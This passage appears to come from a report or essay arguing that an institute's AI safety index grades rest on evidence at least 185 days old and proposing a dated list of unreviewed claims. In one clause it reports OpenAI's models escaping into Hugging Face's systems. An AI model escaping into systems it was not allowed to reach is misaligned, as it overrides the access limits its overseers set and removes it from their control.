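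On December 5, the evidence behind the index was at least 185 days old. The grades did not reflect the Pentagon review's reported findings, the break-in at Anthropic, or the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems. The institute could tell readers about such events without reconvening its reviewers. It could keep a dated list of new and changed claims next to the grades, with a note that no reviewer has considered them yet.
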